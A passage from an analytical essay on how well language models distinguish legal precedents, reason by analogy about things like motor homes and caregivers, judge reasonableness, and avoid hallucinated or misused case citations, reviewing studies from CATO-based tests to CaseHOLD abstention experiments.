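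The two versions of Qwen3 allow a fairer comparison, because they faced the same pairs. On judging one distinction, the model scored 79 per cent with reasoning and 30 per cent without it, which is little better than guessing at two yes-or-no questions. On finding all the significant distinctions, the version without reasoning got none of the 253 pairs right. The two versions also differed in their training, so the length of the reasoning may not be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues credit the training that produces reasoning models.

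Long reasoning did not guarantee correct answers. In the final task, Qwen3 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash both averaged more than 15,000 tokens per pair, but Qwen3 got three times as many pairs right as Gemini did. In the traces that Zhang and colleagues compare, Qwen3 repeatedly restated its definitions, which was tedious but methodical. gpt-oss-120b wrote much less and missed the path.

### Symbols and stories

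The test may not measure legal skill at all. The models never read a judgment or decided which facts mattered, because CATO's developers had already done both. The models only had to solve a puzzle about a diagram, with all the rules supplied. This task looks much more like logic than legal analysis, so it doesn't seem to fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that training on mathematics and logic may prepare models poorly for legal analysis.

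Ordinary programs are good at such puzzles. The one that produced the answers gets every pair right by definition, and a model allowed to write and run code could presumably build something similar. As early as 1995, Aleven and Ashley found that CATO's written arguments earned 78 per cent of the available marks on a test where two groups of first-semester law students averaged 41 and 46. CATO had no information about why the factors mattered beyond what its makers had built into the list. Aleven and Ashley cautioned that lawyers don't work from a fixed list of factors, and that they use what they know about law and business to argue that a fact is important.

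So a low score on the puzzle is weak evidence that a model would distinguish real cases badly. But Zhang and colleagues argue that stories about familiar areas of law could hide a model's weakness at distinguishing cases, because the model can retrieve and adapt arguments that lawyers have already made. Bare symbols remove that help, so the model has to rely on reasoning.

This is plausible, and it would matter most in disputes that nobody has argued before, where people most need help. But symbols also remove information that a competent lawyer would use. A lawyer who reads that a company left its formula on an open shared drive can see at once why that hurts the company's claim, without tracing arrows from F19. The study reports no human scores, so it's hard to know how many of the 253 pairs a law professor would get right under the same conditions, though I'd guess far from all of them.

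A fairer test would use judgments issued after a model's training ended. One could give the model a precedent and the facts of the new dispute, then check whether it identifies the differences the court relied on. Existing tests on real judgments don't do this. In Demir and Canbaz's test, for example, the models could read the later court's discussion of the precedent.

The study also used models from 2025. Later ones would probably do better on a puzzle with explicit rules, but nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The nearest follow-up, by Zhang and Ashley, searched for factors inside three small models and did not involve comparing cases.

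### Distinguishing a real precedent

Some evidence from real litigation points the other way. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky tested Claude Opus 4 on *Williams v Reed*, a case about federal civil rights claims that he had argued before the US Supreme Court in October 2024. In *Automating oral argument*, he describes giving the model the briefs and key precedents and asking it the justices' actual questions. He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". Some of the model's answers used arguments he hadn't thought of, though it misunderstood a few questions. He judged the answers himself, tidied the transcript, and dropped a couple of questions that no longer made sense after the model's replies.

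Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side. Claude was reluctant to answer because the amendment has nothing to do with the case, but it produced three fluent arguments when he insisted. He reasonably took this as a sign of how quickly a model can think, but the reluctance was the better legal judgement. A model that can connect anything to anything can find a distinction for whichever side asks, and a judge still has to work out which distinctions to reject.

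Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and *TikTok v Garland*, in which TikTok challenged a law that would ban it in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok relied heavily on *Lamont*, a Supreme Court precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. One of the questions asked the government to distinguish it. The model's first answer reached arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after Judge Sri Srinivasan kept pressing him. (On another question, the model accepted a false account of what a different precedent had decided.)

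Ho and Martin picked out this single good answer themselves, and they don't name the model that gave it. The appeals court had decided the case in December 2024, so the model may well have seen the argument and the judgment in training. Zhang and colleagues think that kind of help hides the weakness. Even so, the model found a legally serious difference in full-length legal prose, without a list of factors or a diagram, which counts against any general claim that language models cannot distinguish cases.

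The two results are also compatible because an advocate's task is easier in one way. The question specified the precedent to distinguish and the side to argue for, and one strong difference was enough. Zhang and colleagues' final task required the model to find every significant difference and no others. GPT-5, which judged 92 per cent of single distinctions correctly, might make a good advocate and still fail that task most of the time.

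Ho and Martin noticed a similar limitation when they reversed the roles and had a model write questions for the judges. The number of questions it wrote about each issue was roughly proportional to the space the issue took up in the briefs. Judges often use oral argument to ask about what the parties have avoided, and a lawyer who relies on a weak precedent has good reason not to mention the difference between the two cases that would defeat the argument.

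## Comparing things in the world, and the question of common sense

Comparing two cases is fairly mechanical once each has become a list of factors. But someone first has to decide which factors are present, and in a new situation that may be the whole dispute. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in their 2019 paper that lawyers often settle such questions by comparing things in the world, such as a motor home with a house or a teacher with a mother. Lawyers already know what motor homes and teachers are like, but law reports contain little of this knowledge. Atkinson and Bench-Capon concluded that machines would probably never manage such comparisons in novel cases.

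### Is a motor home a car or a house?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before searching someone's property. In *Carroll v United States* (1925) the Supreme Court made an exception for cars, because a car could be driven away before the police got a warrant. Later decisions added that people expect less privacy in a car, since the state regulates vehicles heavily and the police routinely stop them.

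*California v Carney* (1985) was the first of these cases to involve a motor home. Someone was selling marijuana from it in a San Diego car park, and officers searched it without a warrant and found marijuana in the living area at the back. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe four things that one could compare it to:

| The motor home is like | because | Did the police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
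| a car | it stood in a short-stay public car park | no |
| a dwelling | it had a bed and a refrigerator | yes |
| luggage | it held personal belongings | yes |
| a glove compartment (the rear section only) | it was a closed part of a vehicle | no |

Every fact in the middle column is true, so more facts about motor homes would not have settled the case. The majority likened the motor home to a car because, they said, an objective observer would have concluded from its location that it was in use as a vehicle. This made location a new factor, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon think the same motor home in a trailer park might well have counted as a dwelling. The majority also compared the living area to locked boots and other closed compartments that the police could already search.

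Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought people expect about as much privacy in a motor home parked away from the highway as in a fixed home, and far more than in a footlocker (a small trunk), which the Court had already protected. He noted that luggage differs in that the police can hold it while they wait for a warrant. At one point he called the vehicle a "mobile home", which is a prefabricated house towed to a site. The term certainly helped his side, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon call it misleading, whether or not he chose it deliberately.

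### Is a kindergarten teacher like a mother?

In *Dillon v Legg* (1968) a mother saw her child killed in a car accident and sued the driver for her emotional distress. The lower court rejected her claim because she had not been in physical danger herself. The Supreme Court of California allowed it, and told later courts to consider how near the plaintiff was to the accident, how closely related she was to the victim, and what caused her distress.

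Katharina Stevens, the legal theorist who prefers analogy to rules, asks what should happen if the witness is the child's kindergarten teacher. If "related" means related by blood, the teacher has no claim. But perhaps a mother's claim rests on the love that comes from looking after a child, and a teacher looks after children too. The other side would reply that she looks after many children, each for only a year or so, and that her care is less intimate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add the nurse in *Romeo and Juliet*, to whom none of these objections apply. She brought Juliet up and seems more attached to her than Juliet's mother is.

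Suppose courts had already allowed a mother's claim and refused a cousin's. The teacher would fall somewhere between the two, and the court would have to decide which she resembled more. It could then compare the factors in the ordinary way.

In *Thing v La Chusa* (1989) the same court replaced the open-ended considerations in *Dillon* with requirements. The plaintiff must be closely related to the victim, be present and aware that the victim is being hurt, and suffer distress beyond what a stranger would feel. Maria Thing lost because she didn't see or hear the car hit her son and reached the scene just afterwards. The court added that, except in unusual circumstances, only close family and relatives living in the victim's household should be able to claim.

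The teacher would now almost certainly lose, and Juliet's nurse probably would too. A language model that relied on *Dillon* alone could make an excellent argument about love and care and still give a Californian client bad advice, because the court has mostly ruled out that kind of argument.

### Three uses of these comparisons

Atkinson and Bench-Capon find three points at which a court may need to compare things before it can compare cases:

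1. To place a fact on a scale between decided points, as with the teacher, the mother and the cousin.
2. To choose which feature of a thing matters. The lawyers in *Carney* could treat the motor home as something people use (a vehicle or a dwelling) or as something that holds belongings (luggage or a glove compartment).
3. To decide whether that feature is a matter of degree. One could imagine a scale from a small car to a permanent house, with the motor home partway along it. The majority in *Carney* refused to do this, because the law would then depend on the size of a vehicle and the quality of its fittings. They asked only which way the motor home was being used at the time.

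HYPO and CATO, the trade-secret programs, cannot help with any of these because they start from factors that a person has already identified.

### Why a catalogue of the world was not enough

A program that made such comparisons would need to know what motor homes, footlockers and teachers are like. In 2019 the obvious way to supply this knowledge was an ontology, a hand-built, structured catalogue of kinds of things and their properties. Ashley had proposed building one gradually for law teaching, adding whatever each new case required. That works for cases a teacher has chosen in advance. But a novel case is likely to involve something nobody has entered yet, so the catalogue would have to cover nearly everything from the start.

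In 1984 Douglas Lenat began CYC, an attempt to do that. After 13 years it contained slightly fewer than a million hand-written statements about roughly 50,000 terms. One was that you have to be in the same place as a tool to use it. When an American military research programme tried to use CYC, the engineers had to add some 8,000 concepts and 80,000 statements for the first year's test problem alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon remark that even this addition was larger than any legal ontology yet built. As far as they knew, nobody had tried CYC on law.

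They also had a deeper objection, that a complete catalogue would have to classify motor homes as vehicles or as dwellings, which was the question in *Carney*. The two sides were in effect proposing different catalogues, and the justices chose between them, so nobody could have written the correct entry before the decision.

Machine learning did not seem to solve the problem. The systems that Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss predicted outcomes from statistical patterns in past cases. One correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of 28,000 US Supreme Court decisions. Another reached 79 per cent on 584 European human-rights cases, but the words given to explain its predictions included "January" and "applicant". Programs with hand-written rules were typically reported to handle over 90 per cent of cases in their areas. Past cases are also least likely to be a good guide to novel ones. Atkinson and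 Bench-Capon concluded that analogical reasoning about new situations "is, and is likely to remain, infeasible" for machines.

### What language models change

The practical part of this argument doesn't apply to language models. A model learns facts about motor homes from what owners, dealers and campers have written, so nobody has to enter them by hand. It can also describe the same vehicle as a car for one purpose and a home for another, much as the lawyers in *Carney* did.

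The deeper objection has always been weaker than it looks, because it also applies to people. In 1984 no lawyer could look up whether a parked motor home was a vehicle or a dwelling, yet lawyers argued both sides. A program that does the same needs a plausible comparison for each side, but it doesn't need to know which will win. The objection is much stronger against a program meant to predict the result.

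But knowing facts about motor homes is different from knowing which of those facts matter legally. The engine matters because the vehicle could leave before a warrant arrived. The number plate matters a little, as a sign of the regulation that lowers people's expectation of privacy. The resale value doesn't matter at all. These distinctions come from the reasons judges gave in *Carroll* and the later cases. If somebody took the wheels off and put the vehicle on blocks, it would still be a motor home, but the first reason for the exception would be gone. To see this, a reader has to combine an everyday fact (this vehicle can't drive away) with a legal reason (police may skip the warrant because a vehicle could drive away).

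So when somebody says that language models lack the common sense for legal analogies, they could mean any of these:

- **Missing knowledge.** The model doesn't know the everyday facts.
- **Failure to apply it.** The model knows the facts, but doesn't use them where they matter.
- **Unusual judgments.** The model's sense of what is normal or reasonable differs from that of ordinary people.

A larger training set might fix missing knowledge and do nothing for the other two.

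### Missing knowledge

This meaning has the least support. As early as 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 puzzles that required carrying a pattern over from letters to ordinary concepts. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", what should "cold cool warm" become? GPT-3 did well on these puzzles, though less evenly on some types of pattern, and on four-word analogies. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, were sceptical of Webb and colleagues' larger claims, but they left four-word analogies out of their own tests because language models solve them easily.

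Current models surely still lack some facts, such as the unwritten customs of a small trade. But the general shortage of everyday facts that defeated CYC isn't a plausible explanation for their mistakes.

### Failure to apply it

Psychologists have tested this with puzzles that need almost no knowledge of the world. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people say "i j k m", because they see that the last letter moved on by one. Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with 57 students on puzzles like this, and with 40 students on grids of digits that followed hidden rules. GPT-3 did better than the average student on both, although some students beat it. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

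Critics suspected that GPT-3 could solve the letter puzzles only because its training data contained many alphabets. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that the tests could not show reasoning about truly new problems. Lewis and Mitchell then tried variants that were unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, showed the new order to the model or person, and set the same kinds of puzzle. On simple puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. On harder puzzles, people and models both did badly, with or without the reordering.

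The models also did much worse when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in a digit grid away from its usual corner, while people did as well as before. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. When the researchers asked which of two stories was more like a third, the models' choices depended on the order of the answers, but people's did not. A lawyer with the same weakness might prefer the comparison with a house because it came last.

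In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets were really testing counting. Finding the letter after next in an unfamiliar order requires working out positions in a list, which models were known to be bad at. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run small programs to look up the positions, its accuracy rose to about the level of human participants.

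In that experiment, GPT-4 without the programs was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with them usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning, and that part would not show that counting was the problem. Lewis and Mitchell had also confirmed that the models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet when asked directly, so in at least some puzzles the models failed to use information they could produce.

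The newest follow-up makes it hard to generalise about language models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 1,200 of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles each. Half involved neighbouring letters and half a jump of two places.

| Model | Neighbouring letters (% correct) | Jump of two (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
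| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5 per cent on the puzzles with a jump of two. GPT-5.4 did far better than people on the task that critics had used to show the limits of its predecessors, and GLM-5.3 did far worse. Time spent on each puzzle didn't explain the differences. GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five, at about a minute per puzzle, while GPT-5.4 took 11 seconds.

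Long and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence of general reasoning ability. They used a single scrambled alphabet that had been public for at least two years, so newer models may have been trained on it. Even so, the old claim that models can apply a relation only to familiar material no longer holds for the best models, at least on puzzles this neatly defined.

Legal comparisons are much less tidy than letter puzzles, where the alphabet is given and everyone agrees that the order of the letters matters. In *Carney*, the disagreement was about which features mattered. Tests that use stories are closer to legal comparison, because the reader has to find the likeness beneath different characters and events, but the available results are old. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that an early version of ChatGPT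 picked the best analogy for a story at most 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for people. According to *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that models did well when analogous stories also looked alike and struggled when the likeness was hidden. The likeness was also hidden in the New York product cases, from the belladonna to the coffee urn.

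So failure to apply knowledge was a weakness of earlier models and still is for some recent ones. Whether it affects the best current models in legal comparisons is an open question. An experimenter could test this with something no court has classified, such as a self-driving van with a bed in it, by giving the model the reasons behind the car exception and then changing one fact at a time. Taking off the wheels or connecting the van to a water supply should affect the answer, but changing the colour of the curtains should not.

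### Unusual judgments

Courts constantly ask what is reasonable, and by that they often mean something close to what ordinary people would think. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models share those views by repeating three published experiments with models in place of the human participants. Each session included only one version of a scenario, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to look consistent across versions. Arbel ran every experiment both with and without characters for the models to play, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high-school education.

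In the first experiment, somebody fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. The precaution is either common (90 per cent of people take it) or rare (10 per cent), and either cheap enough to be worth taking or too expensive. Legal textbooks tend to stress the cost and treat common practice only as evidence of what is reasonable. The people in the original study did roughly the opposite, and so did six of the seven models.

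In the second experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the shop assistant lies about either what the product is or whether it earns points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of the eight models reproduced this odd combination. The table gives averages for people and for models playing characters.

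| Judgment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blame when the precaution is common (21-point scale) | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Extra blame when the precaution is worth its cost (same scale) | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| How much the lie about the product matters (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| How much the lie about the points matters (1 to 7) | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Consent despite the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 2.1 |
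| Consent despite the lie about the points (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to ordinary people than at judging how much it matters. That seems right, but the difficulty with judging how much deserves more emphasis. On the lie about the points, people's average rating was on the consenting side of the midpoint, while the models' average was well on the other side. A judge who relied on the models to learn whether ordinary people would say the customer had consented would get the wrong answer.

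The characters also make a difference. Without a character to play, the models gave cost about four-fifths as much weight as common practice, whereas people gave it less than a quarter as much weight. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were careless is using the version without a character, which was closer to the textbooks on this point and further from lay opinion.

In the third experiment, about a hidden fee in a contract's small print, all eight models ranked three judgments in the same order as people did. They were most inclined to say that a court would enforce the fee, less inclined to say that the customer had truly consented to it, and least inclined to say that it was fair. Five of the eight were closer overall to ordinary people than to legally trained people, but that could easily be chance. The original studies were all published in 2020 or 2021, so the models' training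 data may have included their findings, and using separate sessions doesn't rule that out.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions with numerical answers to 500 people and to 26 models from 2024 and 2025. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long a traffic stop should take. Half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the other half gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times, with instructions not to reason and to give only a number.

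Patel and colleagues found that the models broadly tracked human opinion. The models' answers were reliably higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions, but the difference was very large on only four. For a traffic stop, the median answer was 12 minutes for people and 15 for models. But Patel and colleagues overstate the agreement when they say that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. People's median answer for how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days, and the models' was 90.

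The models may have got that number from federal law, which generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order. Nearly all the models also said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule, but a California statute presumes 24 hours to be reasonable. They also think that answers to such questions are unlikely to be in the training data, which is doubtful for these two questions. The instructions asked for judgments in a legal setting, so a model that recalled the legal figure arguably followed them better than most of the people did.

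Other differences are harder to explain this way. The models thought a car maker should spend 5 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, while people said 15. The models also allowed employers to bar former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, while people allowed six. Patel and colleagues see a possible lean towards governments and companies, but caution that they did not design the questions to detect one. They also report that the models' answers were closer to those of men, and of white, older and more educated people. These differences were tiny (a similarity of 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women). Their statistical significance isn't strong evidence, because it comes from repeatedly resampling the same answers.

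Of the three meanings, unusual judgments therefore have the clearest support in tests of fairly recent models, although some of them may be better law. The lack of variety in the models' answers could be a bigger problem than their averages. When models were asked what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of their answers were exactly $50, while people's answers varied widely. Arbel suggests that judges could use models to check their intuitions in cases like *Leonard v PepsiCo*, where a man claimed a fighter jet that a television advertisement had offered in exchange for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim because she thought no reasonable person could have taken the offer seriously. To check that, she would have needed to know whether a minority of viewers took it seriously, and a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer could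 easily miss that minority. Giving the models characters to play may restore some of the disagreement, but Arbel mainly compared averages, which don't show whether it did.

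## What models do when no close precedent exists

A court can compare a kindergarten teacher with a mother only if an earlier decision was about a mother. Sometimes no case that close exists, because courts haven't ruled on many combinations of facts. Someone who asks a language model about the law usually can't tell whether no close case exists or the model missed one, and they will probably get a fluent answer that cites something either way.

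### Three reasons for a missing case

Suppose a live-in nanny watches a car hit the child she looks after. Courts in her state have let parents claim for the distress of seeing this, and she asks a chatbot whether she can claim too.

Her state's appeal court may already have decided the point in a case about an au pair. Retrieval systems mostly rank documents by how similar their text is to the question, so a search for "nanny" may miss that case and return one about a nanny's unpaid wages. The system ranks some document first even when every match is poor, and the model may base its answer on that document. A careful lawyer who had found only the wages case would state which terms and databases they had searched, and that they had found no decision on carers. They would then look in other ways, such as reading the later decisions that cite the parents' cases.

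Sometimes the only decision comes from a trial court and hardly anyone has written about it. A model answering from its weights will have seen little about that decision in training, but a great deal about *Dillon v Legg*, the Californian case about a mother. It may stretch *Dillon* to cover a nanny in another state, or invent a case with a convincing name. A lawyer who vaguely remembered a case would find and read it before citing it, and would make clear that *Dillon* was about a mother and doesn't bind courts outside California.

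Courts may also never have decided the question. The model may then present it as settled by stating flatly that only relatives can claim. This is hard to catch because every case the model cites might be real and correctly described. The lawyer would write that no court in the state has decided whether a carer can claim, that the nearest decisions allowed a parent's claim and (say) refused a cousin's, and that the nanny has a respectable argument but will probably lose. The nanny then has an answer and knows how far to trust it.

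When a search finds no close precedent, the empty result doesn't show whether none exists or the search missed it. A lawyer who calls a question open is therefore relying on the search having been thorough, and a model would also need some way to judge how thorough the search was.

### Famous cases and obscure ones

Good evidence existed by 2024 that models answer questions about famous cases much more accurately than questions about obscure ones. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. On questions with a checkable answer, such as who wrote the opinion, error rates ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2.

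The models made the most mistakes about trial courts and the fewest about the Supreme Court. Even among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models had sharply lower error rates only on roughly the most prominent tenth. The models also did worse on the oldest and newest decisions. Prominence doesn't explain everything, since the regional appeals court they did worst on was the one in Washington, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

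When the models couldn't produce the right answer, they often repeated the same few answers. Llama 2 attributed far more Supreme Court opinions to Joseph Story than he wrote, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean. The models often gave a year when asked when the Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. Llama 2 was better at rejecting false premises, but often only because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

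Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for harder questions, such as what a case had held. They asked each question twice and counted contradictory answers, which put the error rate for holdings at at least 63 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, since a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the stated holdings against a legal database and confirmed only 42.

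Those models are long out of date, but Liu and colleagues also tested their successors. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents, then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the results. Around a quarter of the citations in the GPT-3.5 documents led to no real case or to a different case from the one named. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose again to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1.

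Newer models cite less famous cases, but this doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. GPT-4o chose the least famous cases of any model and still made the fewest mistakes. Other courts had typically cited its choices 105 times, compared with more than 500 times for GPT-3.5's.

Models also seem to know precedents less well than statutes in Japan, where codes are the main source of law. An annotator for *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers, and marked 67 per cent of the precedents and 15 per cent of the statutes as hallucinated.

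### Real cases that say something else

Invented cases are therefore much rarer than they were in the GPT-3.5 era. But Liu and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the case existed under the right name, even if it was irrelevant to the point it was cited for.

Another kind of error is citing a real case for something it doesn't say. In *Jakes v Youngblood* (2025), heard in a federal court in Pennsylvania, the defendant's lawyer argued that a plaintiff must show exactly what a defamatory statement said and where it came from. The brief claimed that the court in *Blackwell v Eskin* (2007), a Pennsylvania appeal decision, had "emphasized" this. *Blackwell* is a real case, and the citation leads to it, but the opinion doesn't discuss whether a complaint has to identify the defamatory words.

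Such errors are common in the filings that courts have caught. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The tracker probably undercounts these errors more than it undercounts invented cases, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, but someone has to read the opinion to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

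*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also support the proposition for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. A judge would apply this test, which is stricter than the one most measurements use.

Models can help with the checking, though not yet very efficiently. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some false holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*, and asked models to find them. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, caught 84 per cent of the errors and 83 per cent of the misstated holdings. But its F1 score, which combines catching errors with avoiding false alarms, was only 55 per cent, which implies that roughly three in five of its warnings were wrong.

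### Research tools that search first

Companies that sell legal databases have promoted retrieval as the cure for hallucination. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three retrieval-based products for *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

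Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65 per cent of its answers correct and properly supported. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection, gave no answer or an unsupported one 62 per cent of the time, and only 19 per cent of its answers were accurate. When it did give a full answer with sources, it was wrong about as often as it was right, so declining often did not make its answers reliable.

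A search can go wrong when there is nothing to find. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The case's only obvious connection to the question is the name Luther.

Other mistakes came from misreading a case the tool had found. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online world Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by Second Life's operator. Magesh and colleagues also warn that a model's training data may contain so much about a general rule that the model applies it even when the search finds an exception.

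The products did best on 22 questions that rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with stealing sunlight from someone's solar panels. Encouragingly, the tools often recognised that no authority supports such a claim. But stealing sunlight is absurd, unlike a nanny's claim for distress, and the study didn't separately measure plausible questions that no court had decided.

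The products have surely changed since 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to their current versions. Later evidence suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o to check everyday claims about what the Supreme Court had decided. GPT-4o did worse with open web search than without it, because it often retrieved cases that were only loosely relevant. A known case supported or contradicted each claim, so this was purely a failure to find or recognise the right case. Demir reports that in October 2026, the filings before a federal court in *Mercante v Tarzia* included legal propositions that their author had got from Westlaw's AI and admitted never checking.

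### Telling a model to stop

One way to keep models from answering when they shouldn't is to tell them when to stop. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, using trade-secret disputes described by CATO's factors. They gave each model a new dispute and two precedents, one for each side, and asked for a three-step argument in which the plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites the other one, and the plaintiff distinguishes that. They told the model to output a set phrase and stop if the new dispute shared no factors with the precedents.

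When the cases shared factors, the models rarely cited facts that weren't in them, but they often omitted some that were. In 30 further sets, the new dispute shared no factors with either precedent. The table shows the share of these sets in which each model stopped.

| Model | Stopped as instructed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 23 |
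| Llama 3 70B | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the unwanted arguments contained no misattributed facts, but one of their examples contradicts this. DeepSeek's reasoning included a note to stop if the cases had no factors in common, but the model then wrongly listed two factors as present in both the new dispute and the precedent.

Stopping may not always have been the right legal answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example of an impossible set, the new plaintiff took security measures and the defendant used invasive techniques to get the secret. In one of the precedents, the plaintiff had disclosed its secret in negotiations and in public, had no factors in its favour, and still won. The two cases share no factors, but any lawyer for the new plaintiff would cite that precedent. If a plaintiff can win with two factors against it and none for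 it, a plaintiff with two for it and none against it should win easily. Under the result model, the precedent compels that outcome.

The cases in the real test had about 12 factors each, so few can have been this lopsided. But they were unnatural in another way, because two disputes that each had a dozen of the 26 possible factors would nearly always share some. The test is good evidence that most of these models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, ignored a plain instruction. It is weaker evidence about whether they could recognise a gap in the law, where the precedents usually share some facts with the new case but not enough.

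### Taking away the right answer

Demir tested newer models, from October 2026, on a larger scale. American judges often follow a citation with a short statement in brackets of what the cited case held. In CaseHOLD, an existing test, the model gets a passage with that statement removed and has to choose it from five real holdings with similar wording. Demir used all 5,314 items and added a sixth option, "none of these", to each. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

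In one passage, a court refused to introduce a remedy just because it looked fairer in hindsight. When the correct holding was removed, all six models that generate text chose a holding about claims and remedies that someone had pursued too late. That holding mentions remedies, but it isn't what the court cited the case for.

Demir compared these six with four decision models. Decision models are also built on language models, but they return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026.

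| Model | Correct on the original test (%) | Chose a holding when none was right (%) | Chose "none" when a holding was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision) | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 72.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
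| Mistral Small | 70.9 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

Scores on the original test are a poor guide to how cautious a model is when no holding is right. Gemini and pplx-decider are tied on that test, but pplx-decider chose a wrong holding far more often in such cases.

Jev made the fewest of these wrong choices, but partly because it chose "none" so often, including for a quarter of the items that had a right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir tested separately, made even fewer (21.8 per cent), but it also rejected most of the correct holdings. Gemini was best at distinguishing items that had a right answer from those that didn't. The advantage of a decision model is that users can choose how cautious it should be by setting the probability of "none" at which it stops.

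Asking a generative model to rate its confidence helps less. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91 per cent to the holdings it chose when none of the options was right.

Demir then combined the two kinds of model in three ways:

- Agreement gate: accept an answer only if both models give it, and send the rest to a person.
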